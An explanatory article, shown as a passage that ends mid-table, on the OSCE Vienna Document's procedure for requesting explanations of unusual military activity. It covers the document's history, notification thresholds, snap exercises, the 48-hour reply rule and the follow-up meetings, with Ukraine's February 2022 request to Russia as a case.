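# The Vienna Document procedure for demanding an explanation of unusual military activity

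## The Vienna Document and the bodies that run it

The Vienna Document is an agreement on military transparency among the 57 participating States of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE), which include nearly every country in Europe as well as Russia, the Central Asian republics, the United States and Canada. It lets any participating State ask another to explain an unusual military activity. The state asked has 48 hours to reply, and the asking state can call meetings if the reply does not satisfy it. Davis recounts in *The Russia–Ukraine War and conventional arms control in Europe* that Ukraine used the procedure on 11 February 2022 to ask Russia about military activities near the Ukrainian border and in occupied Crimea. Russia did not reply within 48 hours, stayed away from the two meetings that followed, and invaded on 24 February.

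### Exercises that could hide an attack

Diplomats class the procedure among the confidence- and security-building measures (CSBMs). *Confidence- and Security-building Measures in the New Europe* (2004), a book from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), describes these as "voluntary rules of openness, restraint and cooperation in military affairs". They grew out of a problem with military exercises in Cold War Europe. A large exercise takes troops out of barracks, brings up fuel and ammunition and puts commanders in the field, often close to a border. An army preparing to attack has to do the same, so a neighbour could not easily tell one from the other. It could mobilise and alarm the other side, or wait and perhaps lose the first days of a war. The Warsaw Pact, the Soviet-led alliance, had held manoeuvres in Czechoslovakia in June 1968 and invaded the country that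 August.

The first attempt at a remedy was the Helsinki Final Act of 1975, in which the 35 states of the Conference on Security and Co-operation in Europe (CSCE), the forerunner of the OSCE, promised one another 21 days' notice of any manoeuvre with more than 25,000 troops. The Act only encouraged them to announce smaller manoeuvres and to invite observers, and on Soviet territory the measures applied only within 250 kilometres of the European borders. A history of the talks in the U.S. Department of State's *Document of The Stockholm Conference* (1986) describes these measures as modest, which seems fair.

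According to the same history, the states agreed at a follow-up meeting in Madrid, which ended in 1983, that the next measures should be militarily significant, politically binding, verifiable and valid for all of Europe, including Soviet territory as far as the Ural Mountains. Negotiations opened in Stockholm in January 1984, and the states spent a year and a half debating what the talks were for. The Soviet Union and its allies favoured general declarations, while the NATO states wanted specific duties that others could check. A substantial agreement looked possible only in late summer 1986, when the Soviet Union showed it was willing to accept inspections on its own territory. The Madrid mandate required the conference to end on 19 September, so the delegates stopped the conference clock that evening and adopted the Stockholm Document three days later.

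Under the Stockholm Document a state had to give 42 days' notice of any activity involving at least 13,000 troops or 300 tanks, if it organised them as a division or as two or more brigades or regiments. If the activity involved more than 17,000 troops, the state had to invite observers from every participating State. It could not hold an activity of more than 40,000 troops without announcing it a year ahead, or one of more than 75,000 without forecasting it two years ahead. It also had no right to refuse an inspection. These rules made a neighbour's troop movements somewhat easier to interpret, because a concentration of 50,000 troops that nobody had announced the year before was now a breach, whatever its purpose.

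The scheme depended on plans, though, and did little to cover activities outside them. If a government called out troops without warning them, as it might to test their readiness, the 42-day rule did not apply, and the government only had to give notice when the activity began. Governments did not have to give notice of activities by forces below the thresholds. A neighbour alarmed by either kind of movement could ask for an inspection, but it had no agreed way to get an explanation by a fixed time. As IAI, an Italian institute of international affairs, points out, neither the Helsinki nor the Stockholm measures gave the states a permanent multilateral mechanism for consultation.

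### From the first Vienna Document to the fifth

The next agreement introduced the right to demand an explanation. Negotiators met in Vienna from March 1989, and on 17 November 1990 the participating States, by then 34, adopted the first Vienna Document. It kept the Stockholm measures and added new ones, including a chapter on "risk reduction" that opens with the procedure for unusual military activities. The CSCE's *Vienna Document 1990* (1990) already has the main features of today's version: a request, a reply within 48 hours, and then meetings.

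Of the rights to ask questions in the text, only the procedure for unusual military activities had a deadline in hours. A state could also query another's military budget, and the other would "make every effort" to answer fully and promptly. A state affected by a hazardous military incident could ask for clarification and would receive a "prompt response".

Four more versions followed, in 1992, 1994, 1999 and 2011. Each incorporated the measures of the one before and added new ones, so the procedure carried over from text to text (it was paragraph 17 in 1990 and is paragraph 16 now). The opening paragraphs of the 1992 version, reproduced by CVCE, an archive of European history, describe it as a set of new measures joined to those already adopted. According to *Vienna Document 2011*, an OSCE article on the latest revision, the states last changed the thresholds for notice and observation in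 1992, and armies in Europe have since become much smaller.

The states adopted the 1994 version in Budapest on 28 November, days before a summit in the same city decided to turn the CSCE from a conference into an organisation, the OSCE. The change took effect on 1 January 1995 (SIPRI). The 1999 version remained current until 30 November 2011, when a special meeting in Vienna reissued the document. OSCE (2011) lists the changes, which are mostly technical. They include which air bases must receive visitors, how precisely states must give the co-ordinates of their units, and when inspections may take place. The states also agreed to reissue the text at least every five years, but they have not done so since, and the 2011 version is still current.

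### What the 2011 document contains, and where it applies

Most of the document deals with routine openness. Each year every state sends all the others an account of its forces, defence planning and military budget. The report on forces is due by 15 December and follows a pattern set in 1990. It lists units down to brigade or regiment level and gives each unit's headquarters location, peacetime strength and numbers of tanks, helicopters, artillery pieces and other heavy weapons. The states also let one another visit air bases and see new types of weapon.

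Other chapters cover particular activities. According to Davis, a state must currently give advance notice of exercises and deployments of more than 9,000 troops, 250 tanks, 500 armoured combat vehicles or 250 pieces of artillery. It must also admit observers when an activity exceeds 13,000 troops, 300 tanks, 500 armoured combat vehicles or 250 pieces of artillery. Another chapter provides for inspections and for visits to check the reported data.

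The annual exchange helps states use the request procedure. The document defines unusual activity partly as activity by forces outside their "normal peacetime locations", which states know from one another's reports. Without those reports, it is harder to judge whether an activity is unusual. Russia's head of delegation announced in January 2023 that Moscow would not supply its data for that year, according to the regional news site Mamul.am.

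These rules apply only within what the document calls the zone of application. Its core is the whole of Europe, from the Atlantic to the Urals, and it expanded to include the Central Asian states when they joined after the Soviet Union broke up. Coverage depends on where forces are, regardless of nationality, so American troops are covered in Germany but not in Texas. Russian forces based in eastern Siberia are also outside the zone, but large transfers of troops from beyond the Urals into the zone have required notice since Stockholm. A request about unusual activity can therefore concern any units active in the zone, wherever they are normally based. The zone includes Crimea and the Russian regions that border Ukraine.

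The Vienna Document covers the sea less clearly. Since 1986, notices of land exercises have had to mention naval gunfire and other support from ships, but an exchange of information on naval forces was still a proposal when the OSCE surveyed ideas for further reform after the 2011 revision.

### The bodies

The OSCE has two regular decision-making bodies, both in Vienna and both made up of delegations from all 57 states. The Permanent Council handles the organisation's political business. The Forum for Security Co-operation handles military matters, including the Vienna Document. The Forum negotiates changes to the text and adopted the 2011 version.

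The states created the Forum at a summit in Helsinki in 1992, and it first met on 22 September of that year. At first, it had 52 participating states and its chair changed every week, according to Simonet's thirtieth-anniversary history, *The OSCE Forum for Security Co-operation (FSC)* (2022). Chairs now serve for about four months. The Forum meets weekly, and it held its thousandth plenary meeting on 9 February 2022, two days before Ukraine sent its request to Russia.

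The OSCE as a whole also has a chair, which a different state takes each year. That state's foreign minister serves as Chairperson-in-Office and leads the organisation's political work. The chair of the Forum is a separate office, usually held by a different state.

The Conflict Prevention Centre is older than the Forum. The CSCE decided to create it in the Charter of Paris, the declaration with which its leaders marked the end of the Cold War in November 1990. Its purpose was "to assist the Council in reducing the risk of conflict". The Council was the regular meeting of foreign ministers. Under the request procedure in the 1990 Vienna Document, two states that could not agree on a venue would meet at the Centre, which would also serve as the forum for any meeting of all the states. The leaders also set up a Consultative Committee to discuss the agreed measures, with a special focus, Simonet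 writes, on unusual military activities. The OSCE copy of the founding text shows that they set its first meeting for 3 December 1990 and gave the chair to Yugoslavia.

The foreign ministers abolished the Consultative Committee in 1993, and the Centre is now a department of the OSCE's Secretariat. Its staff supports the states but makes no decisions for them. When a state asks for a meeting of all participating States on an unusual military activity, the Permanent Council and the Forum hold it jointly.

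### Politically binding, and by consensus

The states call the Vienna Document politically binding, meaning that their governments have committed to one another to carry it out but that it creates no obligation in international law. Because it is not a treaty, no parliament has to ratify it, and the 2011 version took effect on 1 December, the day after the Forum adopted it. For the same reason, a state that receives no reply to its request has no court to go to, and the document sets no penalty for failing to reply.

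A political commitment does give the other states standing to complain. In the 1999 Charter for European Security, adopted at their Istanbul summit, the OSCE states declared themselves "responsible to each other" for carrying out their commitments and called those commitments matters of "immediate and legitimate concern" to all. A government that moves troops on its own territory therefore cannot easily answer that the movement is nobody else's business, because it has already agreed otherwise.

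It is doubtful that the Vienna Document is weak because it lacks legal force, since legally binding arms control treaties in Europe have also faltered. The Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe limited tanks, artillery and other heavy weapons, but Russia suspended its participation in 2007 and stopped complying altogether in 2015. The Treaty on Open Skies allowed members to fly observation flights over one another's territory, and Davis judges it at risk of failure after the United States and Russia left in 2020 and 2021. He calls the Vienna Document "the last pillar standing" by the winter of 2021–22. It also covers more countries. The treaty on conventional forces began as a negotiation among the 23 members of NATO and the Warsaw Pact, whereas the Vienna Document commits every OSCE state, including neutral countries.

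The states adopted the document by consensus and can change it only by consensus. In OSCE practice, a decision passes without a vote if no participating State objects, so an objection from San Marino blocks a decision just as one from the United States would. An advantage of this rule is that every government has itself accepted every commitment, and Russia, like all the others, agreed to the 48-hour deadline for replies.

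The states have been able to agree on little since 2011. According to Simonet, in 2017 Austria, which held the OSCE chair, and Serbia, which chaired the Forum, proposed a declaration to mark the Forum's twenty-fifth anniversary, but even this failed to reach consensus. After the 2011 revision, the states had about eighteen proposals for further changes, some of them to lower the thresholds, and the OSCE article of the time expressed hope that a thorough modernisation had begun. The states did agree on four changes, including notice of some major activities below the thresholds. They apply these as a supplement known as Vienna Document Plus but have not added them to the document itself. Davis attributes the deadlock over the rest to Russia, which made modernisation conditional on changes in NATO's conduct, and to NATO members, which accused Russia of not complying with the existing text and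 of exploiting its loopholes.

Only decisions the participating States make together require consensus, so a state can block any joint finding about its own forces. Any participating State can send a request or call for a meeting without permission, and the state that receives the request cannot veto either.

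## What a state may ask about

The first sentence of paragraph 16 in OSCE's *Vienna Document 1999 of the Negotiations on Confidence- and Security-Building Measures* (1999) defines which activities a state may ask about, and the states kept its wording in 2011. They promise to consult one another about any "unusual and unscheduled activities" that their forces carry out away from their "normal peacetime locations". The activities must also be "militarily significant", take place inside the zone of application, and be ones "about which a participating State expresses its security concern".

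### The tests in paragraph 16

The text does not define "unusual". A neighbour can judge it only against what the other army normally does, which it knows from the annual data exchange and earlier exercises. "Unscheduled" is easier to check for large activities, because each state circulates a yearly calendar of those that require advance notice, but smaller activities do not appear in it. Even for large ones, governments can disagree about whether an activity counts as scheduled, since a general staff may plan a surprise alert months ahead and tell nobody outside headquarters. The U.S. Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Guidance for the Implementation of the Vienna Document 1999 and Associated Documents* (2006) instructs American commanders to leave alerts out of the calendar even when a higher headquarters has planned them in advance.

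States can mostly tell from the annual reports whether forces are outside their normal peacetime locations. A unit that prepares for war inside its own barracks does not meet this test, however alarming its preparations look. Another rule partly fills this gap. A state that plans to add more than 1,000 troops to a combat unit for more than 21 days must report this in the annual exchange or, failing that, 42 days ahead. If it gives the troops no warning, it can wait to report the increase until it takes effect.

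Anyone with a map can usually tell whether an activity is inside the zone. The term "militarily significant" is much vaguer, because the states did not define it by number of troops, type of weapon or duration. In *Coping with Uncertainty*, a study of the procedure's first decade, Dunay (2001) explains that the drafters chose ambiguous wording so that it would exclude no significant activity. He rejects as unfounded some observers' view that the aim was to expose covert operations that might hide preparations for an attack. However, he accepts that the states expected the procedure to cover concealed activities that other rules missed.

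Unlike the other requirements, the asking state meets the requirement of a security concern simply by stating one. It does not have to be a neighbour or show that the activity threatens it, so Portugal could ask about a deployment in Kazakhstan. The request has to give the cause of the concern, but the cause does not have to convince anyone.

Nobody rules on the other tests before the request goes out, and the text doesn't give that job to the Conflict Prevention Centre or the Chairperson-in-Office. The Permanent Council and the Forum for Security Co-operation can assess the situation, but only at a joint meeting, and the reply should have arrived by then. Dunay describes the procedure as under the "full and exclusive control" of the state that invokes it. He contrasts it with the procedure for political emergencies adopted in Berlin in June 1991, under which a state can make a request alone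 but needs the support of twelve others to get a meeting.

A government could misuse this freedom by asking about a routine exercise just to embarrass a rival. The main restraint is that every other participating State receives the request and the reply and can see how serious the concern was. The risk of misuse seems acceptable, because if some body had to admit each request first, the state being asked could argue about admissibility while its troops kept moving.

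### The thresholds for notice and observers

The rules on advance notice and observers depend on numerical thresholds instead. *The Future of the Vienna Document* (Shakirov, 2019) gives the figures for the 2011 version, which match those of 1999. The landing figure for notice comes from the 1999 text. An activity triggers the duty if it reaches any one figure in a table row.

| Duty | Troops | Tanks | Armoured combat vehicles | Artillery pieces | Troops in an amphibious, heliborne or parachute landing |
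|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Give notice, normally 42 days ahead | 9,000 | 250 | 500 | 250 | 3,000 |
| Invite observers | 13,000 | 300 | 500 | 250 | 3,500 |
| Reply to a request about unusual activity | no figure | no figure | no figure | no figure | no figure |

The notice thresholds for land exercises and concentrations still apply only if the troops form a division or at least two brigades or regiments, a condition kept from Stockholm. The Joint Chiefs of Staff tell commanders to check this condition before they count anything. On their reading, a brigade is present if its command post is "in the field", meaning outside a garrison, and troops who take part from their permanent barracks do not count. The troops must also be engaged in a single activity under one operational command. A government can therefore move a great many soldiers without having to give notice, depending on how it has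 organised them.

Suppose two brigades leave their bases one night and arrive at an open training area 30 kilometres from a neighbour's border. Together they have 8,000 troops, 200 tanks, 400 armoured combat vehicles and 150 artillery pieces. They meet the condition about organisation, but all four figures are below the thresholds, so their government has no duty to announce the move or invite observers. Nor does it have to report the move as unusual, because the Vienna Document contains no general duty to report unusual military activity. According to Dunay, Albania made this point to Russia in May 1999, after Russia asked about "unusual military activity" on Albanian territory.

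The neighbour can still ask for an explanation, because the brigades are away from the locations their government reported, no calendar lists the move, and the training area is inside the zone. It would be hard to argue that 200 tanks so close to a border have no military significance. Once the neighbour sends a request stating its concern, the other government has 48 hours to reply.

With 1,000 more troops, the government would also have had to notify all the participating States, but the neighbour's right to ask would have been the same. The notification thresholds are a rough guide to danger. A force of 9,000 infantry in trucks requires notice, while one with 8,900 troops, 240 tanks, 490 armoured combat vehicles and 240 artillery pieces is below every threshold.

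### Snap exercises and split exercises

A snap exercise is called without warning to the troops who take part. Paragraph 41 keeps the Stockholm exception for such exercises, so a government gives notice only when they begin and need not invite observers if they last less than 72 hours. The Joint Chiefs of Staff add that in a longer alert, observers may see only the part after the first 72 hours. A neighbour may therefore learn of a movement of 20,000 troops only when it starts, and the exercise may end before any observer has a right to attend.

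Governments can also avoid giving notice by splitting an exercise, because the thresholds apply to each activity separately. The Joint Chiefs of Staff define a single activity as a self-contained one and count each exercise in a series by itself. A general staff that wants 24,000 troops in the field can hold three exercises of 8,000 at the same time, each with its own commander, and give no notice of any. This breaks the rule if one headquarters is directing all three, but outsiders would find that much harder to establish than the number of tanks in a field.

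NATO complains that Russia uses these gaps deliberately. According to Shakirov, a Russian analyst writing for the PIR Center, a Moscow think tank, NATO officials argue that Russia keeps its exercises slightly below 13,000 troops to avoid observers, and has not held one above that level since 1991. Shakirov reports that Western representatives also object to the number of unannounced readiness checks, which they say contradict the spirit of the document, if not the letter.

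War on the Rocks' *Beyond Zapad 2017*, an article about a large Russian exercise, accuses Russia of consistently under-reporting its troop numbers. Anonymous NATO officials told the author that Russia had declared every exercise since 1991 to be below 13,000 troops. The U.S.-led Saber Guardian exercise of 2017 involved some 25,000 troops and was open to observers. This accusation differs from Shakirov's, because a government complies with the rule on observers if it really keeps an exercise at 12,500 troops but breaks it if it declares 12,500 and sends 40,000.

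Shakirov defends Russia only against the complaint about staying below the limit. He writes that both the snap checks and the smaller exercises are in line with Russia's formal commitments, and paragraph 41 plainly permits the checks. He also points out that Russia proposed the 2012 supplement on notice of some activities below the thresholds, which suggests it was not interested only in concealment. Even so, he thinks Russia could be more open about its unannounced checks and could hold one fully observed exercise as a gesture.

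The U.S. Mission to the OSCE (2022) claimed that allies and partners do more than the rules require by regularly giving notice even of contributions below the thresholds. But in an October 2021 statement that the OSCE published, the United States accused Russia, "but not Russia alone", of ignoring its commitments or carrying them out selectively.

Paragraph 16 applies to snap exercises even when they comply with paragraph 41, because the exception in paragraph 41 concerns only the timing of the notice. An alert that appears in no calendar and takes troops out of barracks is close to a textbook case of unscheduled activity. A government asked to explain such an alert must reply, though it may say that it was testing readiness.

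### Whether a small activity can be unusual

A government that does not want to answer may argue that activities below the agreed thresholds for announcement are ordinary and need no explanation. In early 2022 Russian officials defended their exercise in Belarus as within the document's limits (*Russia Claims Its Military Drills Don't Violate the Vienna Document*, The National Interest).

This argument has some merit. "Militarily significant" must exclude some movements, or the states would not have included the phrase, and the thresholds are the only numerical measure of size they have agreed for exercises. A government that trains 6,000 troops on the same range every spring can fairly call the exercise usual.

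The wording suggests, however, that a state may also ask about activities below the notification thresholds. The CSCE text of 1990 defines "notifiable" as "subject to notification" and uses the word for activities above the thresholds throughout the chapter on advance notice, but not in the sentence on unusual activities. That sentence has also stayed the same while the thresholds have changed. In 1990 a government had to give notice of activities involving at least 13,000 troops or 300 tanks, and in 1992 the states lowered these figures to 9,000 and 250. If the thresholds defined what was unusual, a deployment of 11,000 troops would have been outside the procedure in 1991 and inside it two years later.

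The argument would also limit the procedure to large snap exercises and activities that another state had wrongly failed to announce, since governments already announce most activities above the thresholds and put them in the calendar. Early practice was broader. In 1991 Hungary used the procedure to ask Yugoslavia about military aircraft that kept entering Hungarian airspace, a complaint unrelated to troop numbers.

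A state must reply to a request even if it sincerely believes its deployment is too small to matter. Under paragraph 16, the request triggers the 48-hour deadline whether or not the responding State agrees that the activity is unusual. The U.S. Mission to the OSCE took the same position in February 2022, when it described a shared commitment to "respond in good faith to the concerns that other States raise". The responding State can use its reply to explain why it considers the deployment routine. If it could refuse to reply on that ground, a state under suspicion could avoid explaining its activity by calling it routine.

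The wording excludes some worrying activities. If a government has announced an exercise and is carrying it out as planned, a neighbour will struggle to call it "unscheduled", however much the neighbour dislikes the location. But the notice has to give the area and the start and end dates of each phase, so the neighbour has a much better case if the troops stay after the last date or move somewhere else.

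### Hazardous incidents

Paragraph 17 covers "hazardous incidents of a military nature". The states did not define this term either, but a missile that strays across a border or a near-collision between aircraft would be natural examples. The paragraph is meant to prevent misunderstandings after something has gone wrong, whereas paragraph 16 is for a deployment or manoeuvre whose purpose worries another state.

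After an incident covered by paragraph 17, the state whose forces were involved should provide the available information without waiting to be asked. Only an affected state can ask for clarification, whereas any worried state can ask about unusual activity under paragraph 16. Paragraph 17 sets no deadline in hours for the reply and does not let the asking state call a special meeting, but states can discuss the information in the Forum or at their yearly meeting on how they are carrying out the document. Each state also names a contact point for incidents in advance.

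Encounters between NATO and Russian ships and aircraft in and over the Baltic and Black Seas have become more frequent since 2014, according to Shakirov, and this led to proposals to strengthen paragraph 17. Some events could fall under either paragraph 16 or paragraph 17. One aircraft that strays over a border is probably an incident, but repeated flights may be an activity, which is how Hungary treated them in 1991. A state that chooses paragraph 16 gets a deadline for a reply and the right to a meeting.

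## The request and the reply within 48 hours

The two brigades in the earlier example leave their bases at ten on a Sunday night and camp, unannounced, 30 kilometres from the border with their 8,000 troops and 200 tanks. The neighbouring government sees the tanks on Monday, spends a day confirming this, and requests an explanation at noon on Tuesday. The reply is due by noon on Thursday.

### What the neighbour has to write

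Under paragraph 16.1.1 the request must state the cause of the concern and, "to the extent possible", the type and location of the activity, because the requesting state may know little more than that tanks have arrived in an area. It does not have to attach evidence or reveal its source, so a state that intercepted a radio call can write only that it is aware of armour near a certain town.

A neighbour requesting an explanation would be wise to list its questions, although the Vienna Document 1999 does not require this, because the reply must answer "questions raised" (16.1.3). If the neighbour asks only what the brigades are doing, the other government can answer "training". If it asks which units have left their bases, how many tanks they have, who commands them and on what date they will return, the other government must supply those facts or visibly leave them out. The document sets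 no limit on the number of questions.

Paragraph 16.1 directs the request to the participating State "where the activity is taking place". If a third country's brigades are exercising there as guests, this literally means the host, which may know less about their plans than the government that sent them. Under the rules on evaluation visits, which states use to check one another's annual data, the request in such a case goes to both governments at once, and the host replies after consulting the government that sent the troops. Paragraph 16 has no such rule, so a careful requesting State would write to both.

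Read literally, the rule that a request goes to the state where the activity is taking place gives an absurd result in occupied territory. Ukraine's request of February 2022 covered Russian forces in Crimea, so Ukraine should have sent that part of the request to itself. The opening sentence of paragraph 16 supports a better reading, because the states promise there to consult about activities of "their military forces". The government that commands the troops should therefore answer for them.

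### How the message travels

Under the CSCE's *Vienna Document 1990 of the Negotiations on Confidence- and Security-Building Measures* (1990), requests and replies were to go "preferably" through a dedicated communications network, which did not yet exist. According to the OSCE's page *Communications Network*, the Netherlands set it up in 1992, so Hungary could not use it when it questioned Yugoslavia in 1991. The Conflict Prevention Centre now manages the network, which links about 150 terminals in foreign ministries, defence ministries and verification agencies in almost all of the 57 OSCE capitals. The network supplements ordinary diplomatic channels, so a government can still send its request as a note through an embassy.

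Each state must name a contact point that can send and receive messages 24 hours a day. This matters for a procedure with a deadline in hours, because a government can't plausibly claim that a request sat unread over a weekend. (Ukraine sent its request on a Friday.)

Messages may be in any of the OSCE's six working languages (English, French, German, Italian, Russian and Spanish). Each state tells the others at least two languages it prefers for incoming messages, and the sender adds a translation where the recipient needs one to understand the message quickly. Every message begins with a standard header. Where possible, it then follows an agreed format with headings in all six languages, so a duty officer in Madrid can recognise a message from Astana as a request for an explanation before anyone has translated it. The OSCE's *Forum for Security Co-operation Decision No. 2/12* deals with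 the formats for the 2011 text, so the states can revise a format without reopening the Vienna Document. The formats are numbered, and delegates called Ukraine's request an "F10".

A set format works well for co-ordinates and numbers of tanks. The cause of a concern and the explanation given in reply are harder to fit into one, so both sides will usually have to write some free text. They may choose which working language to write it in, and translating it can use up some of the 48 hours.

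A message on the network counts as an official communication of the government that sends it. The recipient may reject a message that has nothing to do with an agreed measure, but it must tell all the other states that it has done so. Rejection would be a weak way to avoid an awkward request under paragraph 16, because such a request is itself an agreed measure and the government would have to tell all the other states that it was not going to answer.

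### When the 48 hours begin

Paragraph 16.1.2 requires the reply to be transmitted "within not more than 48 hours", but does not specify whether the time runs from when the requesting State sends its message or when the responding State receives it. For evaluation visits, the reply is also due in 48 hours, and the text specifies that the count starts on receipt. Receipt seems the natural starting point here too, because a State cannot answer a request it has not received. The difference should be only minutes on the network, but it could be several hours if an ambassador has to deliver the request by hand.

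The 48-hour deadline includes weekends and holidays, and a government cannot extend it. Under the chapter on defence planning, a state that will be late with its yearly information must announce the delay, explain it and give a new date. Paragraph 16 has no similar provision, presumably because a government could then announce a delay and wait until its troops had finished.

Even a punctual reply may come late in the activity. In the example it arrives at noon on Thursday, 86 hours after the brigades left their bases. A 72-hour snap exercise would have ended on Wednesday night, and the best evidence that it was harmless would be that the troops had left the training area. If the brigades were about to attack, they could cover the 30 kilometres to the border in an hour or two. The procedure is better suited to a build-up that lasts weeks, like the one around Ukraine, where 13 days passed between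 the request and the invasion.

Raynova (2016) compares several agreements in *Avoiding and Managing Hazardous Incidents in the Euro-Atlantic Area* and notes that paragraph 16 applies only after the fact, although states may use it to stop an activity before it leads to a serious incident. She also covers a 1989 agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union on dangerous military activities, which provides for direct contact between commanders and sets radio frequencies for ships, aircraft and ground units. Two pilots on a collision course need that kind of channel, because paragraph 16 is for an explanation that a whole government is prepared to endorse, which takes longer to produce.

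### Inside the responding government

Most of the 48 hours is probably spent agreeing on what to say. The contact point passes the request to the officials who handle arms control, and they find out which command is responsible for the brigades. That command reports the units, their numbers, their orders and the planned date of return. Someone then has to decide which of these facts to release, and the foreign ministry, the defence ministry and perhaps a minister's office must approve the text. If an ally's troops are taking part, the ally will want to see it too.

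The officials drafting the reply may have little information to start with. American commanders keep alerts out of the annual calendar, so an official in Washington could not look one up there. An army can prepare by requiring commands to immediately report any sizeable move out of barracks, whether or not it reaches a threshold, and by deciding beforehand who may approve a reply at night.

Preparing the reply takes little work for an ordinary exercise, because the general staff of a functioning army should know where its brigades are and when they will return. If a government that deliberately moved thousands of troops says two days later that it is still collecting the facts, either its staff work is poor or it has not decided what to tell the other states.

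### What the reply must contain

The reply has to answer the questions and add whatever further relevant information would "explain the activity in question and dispel the concern" (16.1.3). The first version, from 1990, required only extra information that "might help to clarify" the activity, which a government could provide without addressing the concern. By 1999 the states had agreed that the reply should also reassure the worried government.

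The participating states did not agree on any facts that every reply must include, although they had done so for advance notice of exercises. A notice gives the activity's name, general purpose, area and dates, the states involved, the level of command, the number of troops and major weapons, and the tactical purpose of each phase. A government may therefore explain a deployment of 8,000 troops in two sentences but have to describe an announced exercise of 9,000 in several pages.

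There are reasons to leave the contents of the reply open. Requests can concern very different things, and a form designed for tank brigades would have been of little use to Yugoslavia when Hungary complained about aircraft. To protect secrets, some governments might also have refused a fixed list for activities they had chosen not to announce. But a short list would fit nearly every deployment: the units involved, their approximate strength, the purpose and the date on which the activity will end. The end date would be especially useful because the neighbour can compare it with what happens, whereas a stated purpose such as "combat training" can be disputed for months.

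The text is also worded as if the activity were innocent. If the brigades are there to threaten the neighbour, their government can't both explain the activity truthfully and dispel the concern.

### Why every state gets a copy

Both the request and the reply go to all the other participating States "without delay" (16.1.4). Under the looser rule on defence planning, states "may" circulate their questions and answers, which are "informational only".

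Circulating the reply to all participating states makes a false reply riskier. The neighbour may have no satellites, but one of the 55 other governments that read the reply probably has, and it can tell the neighbour if the reply doesn't match what it sees. The replying government also can't give one account of the brigades to the neighbour and another to its allies. States that share the concern learn of it early enough to take part in any meeting.

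The disadvantage is that a government may be less frank with 56 readers than with one. It might tell a neighbour in confidence that it moved the brigades because it feared a mutiny in a border garrison, but it would be unlikely to put that in a message to all of Europe, the United States and Canada. Paragraph 16 does not prevent the two governments from also talking privately, so the rule still seems worthwhile. The rule does not require anyone to publish the messages, so the public may learn of a request only if one of the governments announces it.

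### Full answers, denials and silence

How fully a government has complied depends on whether it replied within 48 hours, answered the questions, and explained the activity. The table applies these tests to the possible outcomes. It assumes that the reply is true, which other states have to check separately.

| Outcome | Meets the 48-hour deadline | Answers the questions | Explains the activity |
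|---|---|---|---|
| Full answer | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Partial answer | Yes | Some of them | In part |
| Bare denial | Yes | In form only | No |
| Full answer after the deadline | No | Yes | Yes |
| Silence | No | No | No |

A full answer complies with the wording of the text and serves its purpose even if the neighbour remains worried. The responding State has to provide information to dispel the concern, but it can't control whether the neighbour believes it. A partial answer, such as one that gives the reason for the deployment but not its size, doesn't comply with the wording if the neighbour asked about size, though it may still serve much of the text's purpose. A full answer that arrives a day late clearly breaches the deadline, but the neighbour would probably prefer it to a reply that arrives on time and contains no information.

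A government may deny that it has brigades near the border, a claim that a satellite image can refute. It may admit that the brigades are there but call the activity routine, which can be a good answer if it also says what the troops are doing and when they will leave. Or it may send a bare denial, saying only that no unusual activity is taking place. A bare denial can meet the 48-hour deadline, but it doesn't give the explanation that paragraph 16.1.3 requires. No official or body has the job of ruling that a reply is inadequate, so the two governments can go on disputing the point while the brigades stay where they are.

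A missing reply is much harder to dispute than an inadequate one. Any state can see that 48 hours have passed with no message, and it doesn't need to judge what counts as relevant information. The document sets no penalty for either, so a government that intends to reveal nothing is formally better off sending a single sentence in time than sending nothing. But that sentence is a dated official statement in the files of every other participating State, and if the brigades cross the border a week later, the government has misled all of them in writing. A government that stays silent avoids making that false statement but undeniably breaches the document.

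Under paragraph 16.2, the requesting State may ask for a meeting "after considering the reply provided". A government that had not replied could argue that the requesting State had nothing to consider and therefore no right to a meeting. Accepting that argument would reward the worst breach of the procedure. The wording did not stop Ukraine from getting its meetings in February 2022.

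## The two meetings and what they can decide

A state that is not satisfied with the reply to its request can write again, but paragraph 16 also entitles it to a consultation meeting with the other government (16.2) and to a joint meeting of all 57 states (16.3). For example, a government that has moved two brigades might reply that the troops are on combat training and will go home when it is over, without giving the date its neighbour asked for.

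### The consultation meeting

Only the requesting State can call a consultation meeting. It sends its request to all the other states, and the meeting must take place within 48 hours. According to the OSCE's *Potential of the Vienna Document 1999 Mechanisms to Increase Confidence and Stability*, an undated talk, "every state involved" can call the meeting, but the wording of paragraph 16.2 is narrower.

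The two States choose the venue together. If they can't agree, they meet at the Conflict Prevention Centre in Vienna, so the responding State gains nothing by disputing the location. Each may invite other interested States, especially those that have also expressed concern or might be involved in the activity. The requesting State would benefit from inviting a State with good satellites, and the responding State may want to invite the ally whose troops are taking part. A State that neither invites has no right to attend, but it can send its own request and then call a separate meeting.

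The Chairperson-in-Office or a representative chairs the meeting, prepares a report on it "after appropriate consultations" and sends the report to every participating State without delay. The chair will presumably show a draft to both governments, but the rule requires only consultation, so neither can block the report as it could block a decision by all 57 States. The chair decides how much the report contains, but needs every State's agreement on other business that year and may prefer bland wording.

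Paragraph 16 has no rule for when the chairing state is a party. Ukraine held the chair in 2013, so if a neighbour had asked about Ukrainian forces that year, the Ukrainian foreign minister or a representative would have chaired the meeting and written the report on it.

### The joint meeting

Either government, or both together, can call the joint meeting. The state under suspicion may want one if its brigades really are training and it would rather explain this to everyone at once, or if it thinks the request was made in bad faith and wants to make that complaint in front of the other states.

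The Chairperson-in-Office or a representative has to convene the meeting within 48 hours, and the Permanent Council and the Forum for Security Co-operation hold it jointly. Paragraph 16.3 has no rule on who chairs it, perhaps because both bodies already have chairs and the OSCE's general rules of procedure (reprinted in the OSCE Yearbook, 2008) include a section on their joint meetings. The paragraph also doesn't require a report, presumably because every government is represented at the meeting.

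At the meeting the two governments "will present their points of view" and "endeavour in good faith to contribute to a mutually acceptable solution". The Council and the Forum then assess the situation and may recommend measures to the states involved.

### How the wording changed

The states rewrote these rules considerably between 1990 and 1999. The CSCE text of 1990 provided for both meetings, each within 48 hours, and the CSCE's *Vienna Document 1992 of the Negotiations on Confidence- and Security-Building Measures* (1992) repeated the wording. The OSCE's *Vienna Document 1994 of the Negotiations on Confidence- and Security-Building Measures* (1994) made two changes to the meeting of all states, and the OSCE text of 1999 made many more. The 2011 reissue kept the 1999 rules on both meetings but changed other provisions, including what the OSCE Magazine (2012) calls "certain procedures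 for inspections, evaluation visits and contacts".

| Rule | 1990 and 1992 | 1994 | 1999 and 2011 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who calls the consultation meeting | Requesting State | Requesting State | Requesting State |
| Who may invite other states to it | Responding State | Responding State | Both |
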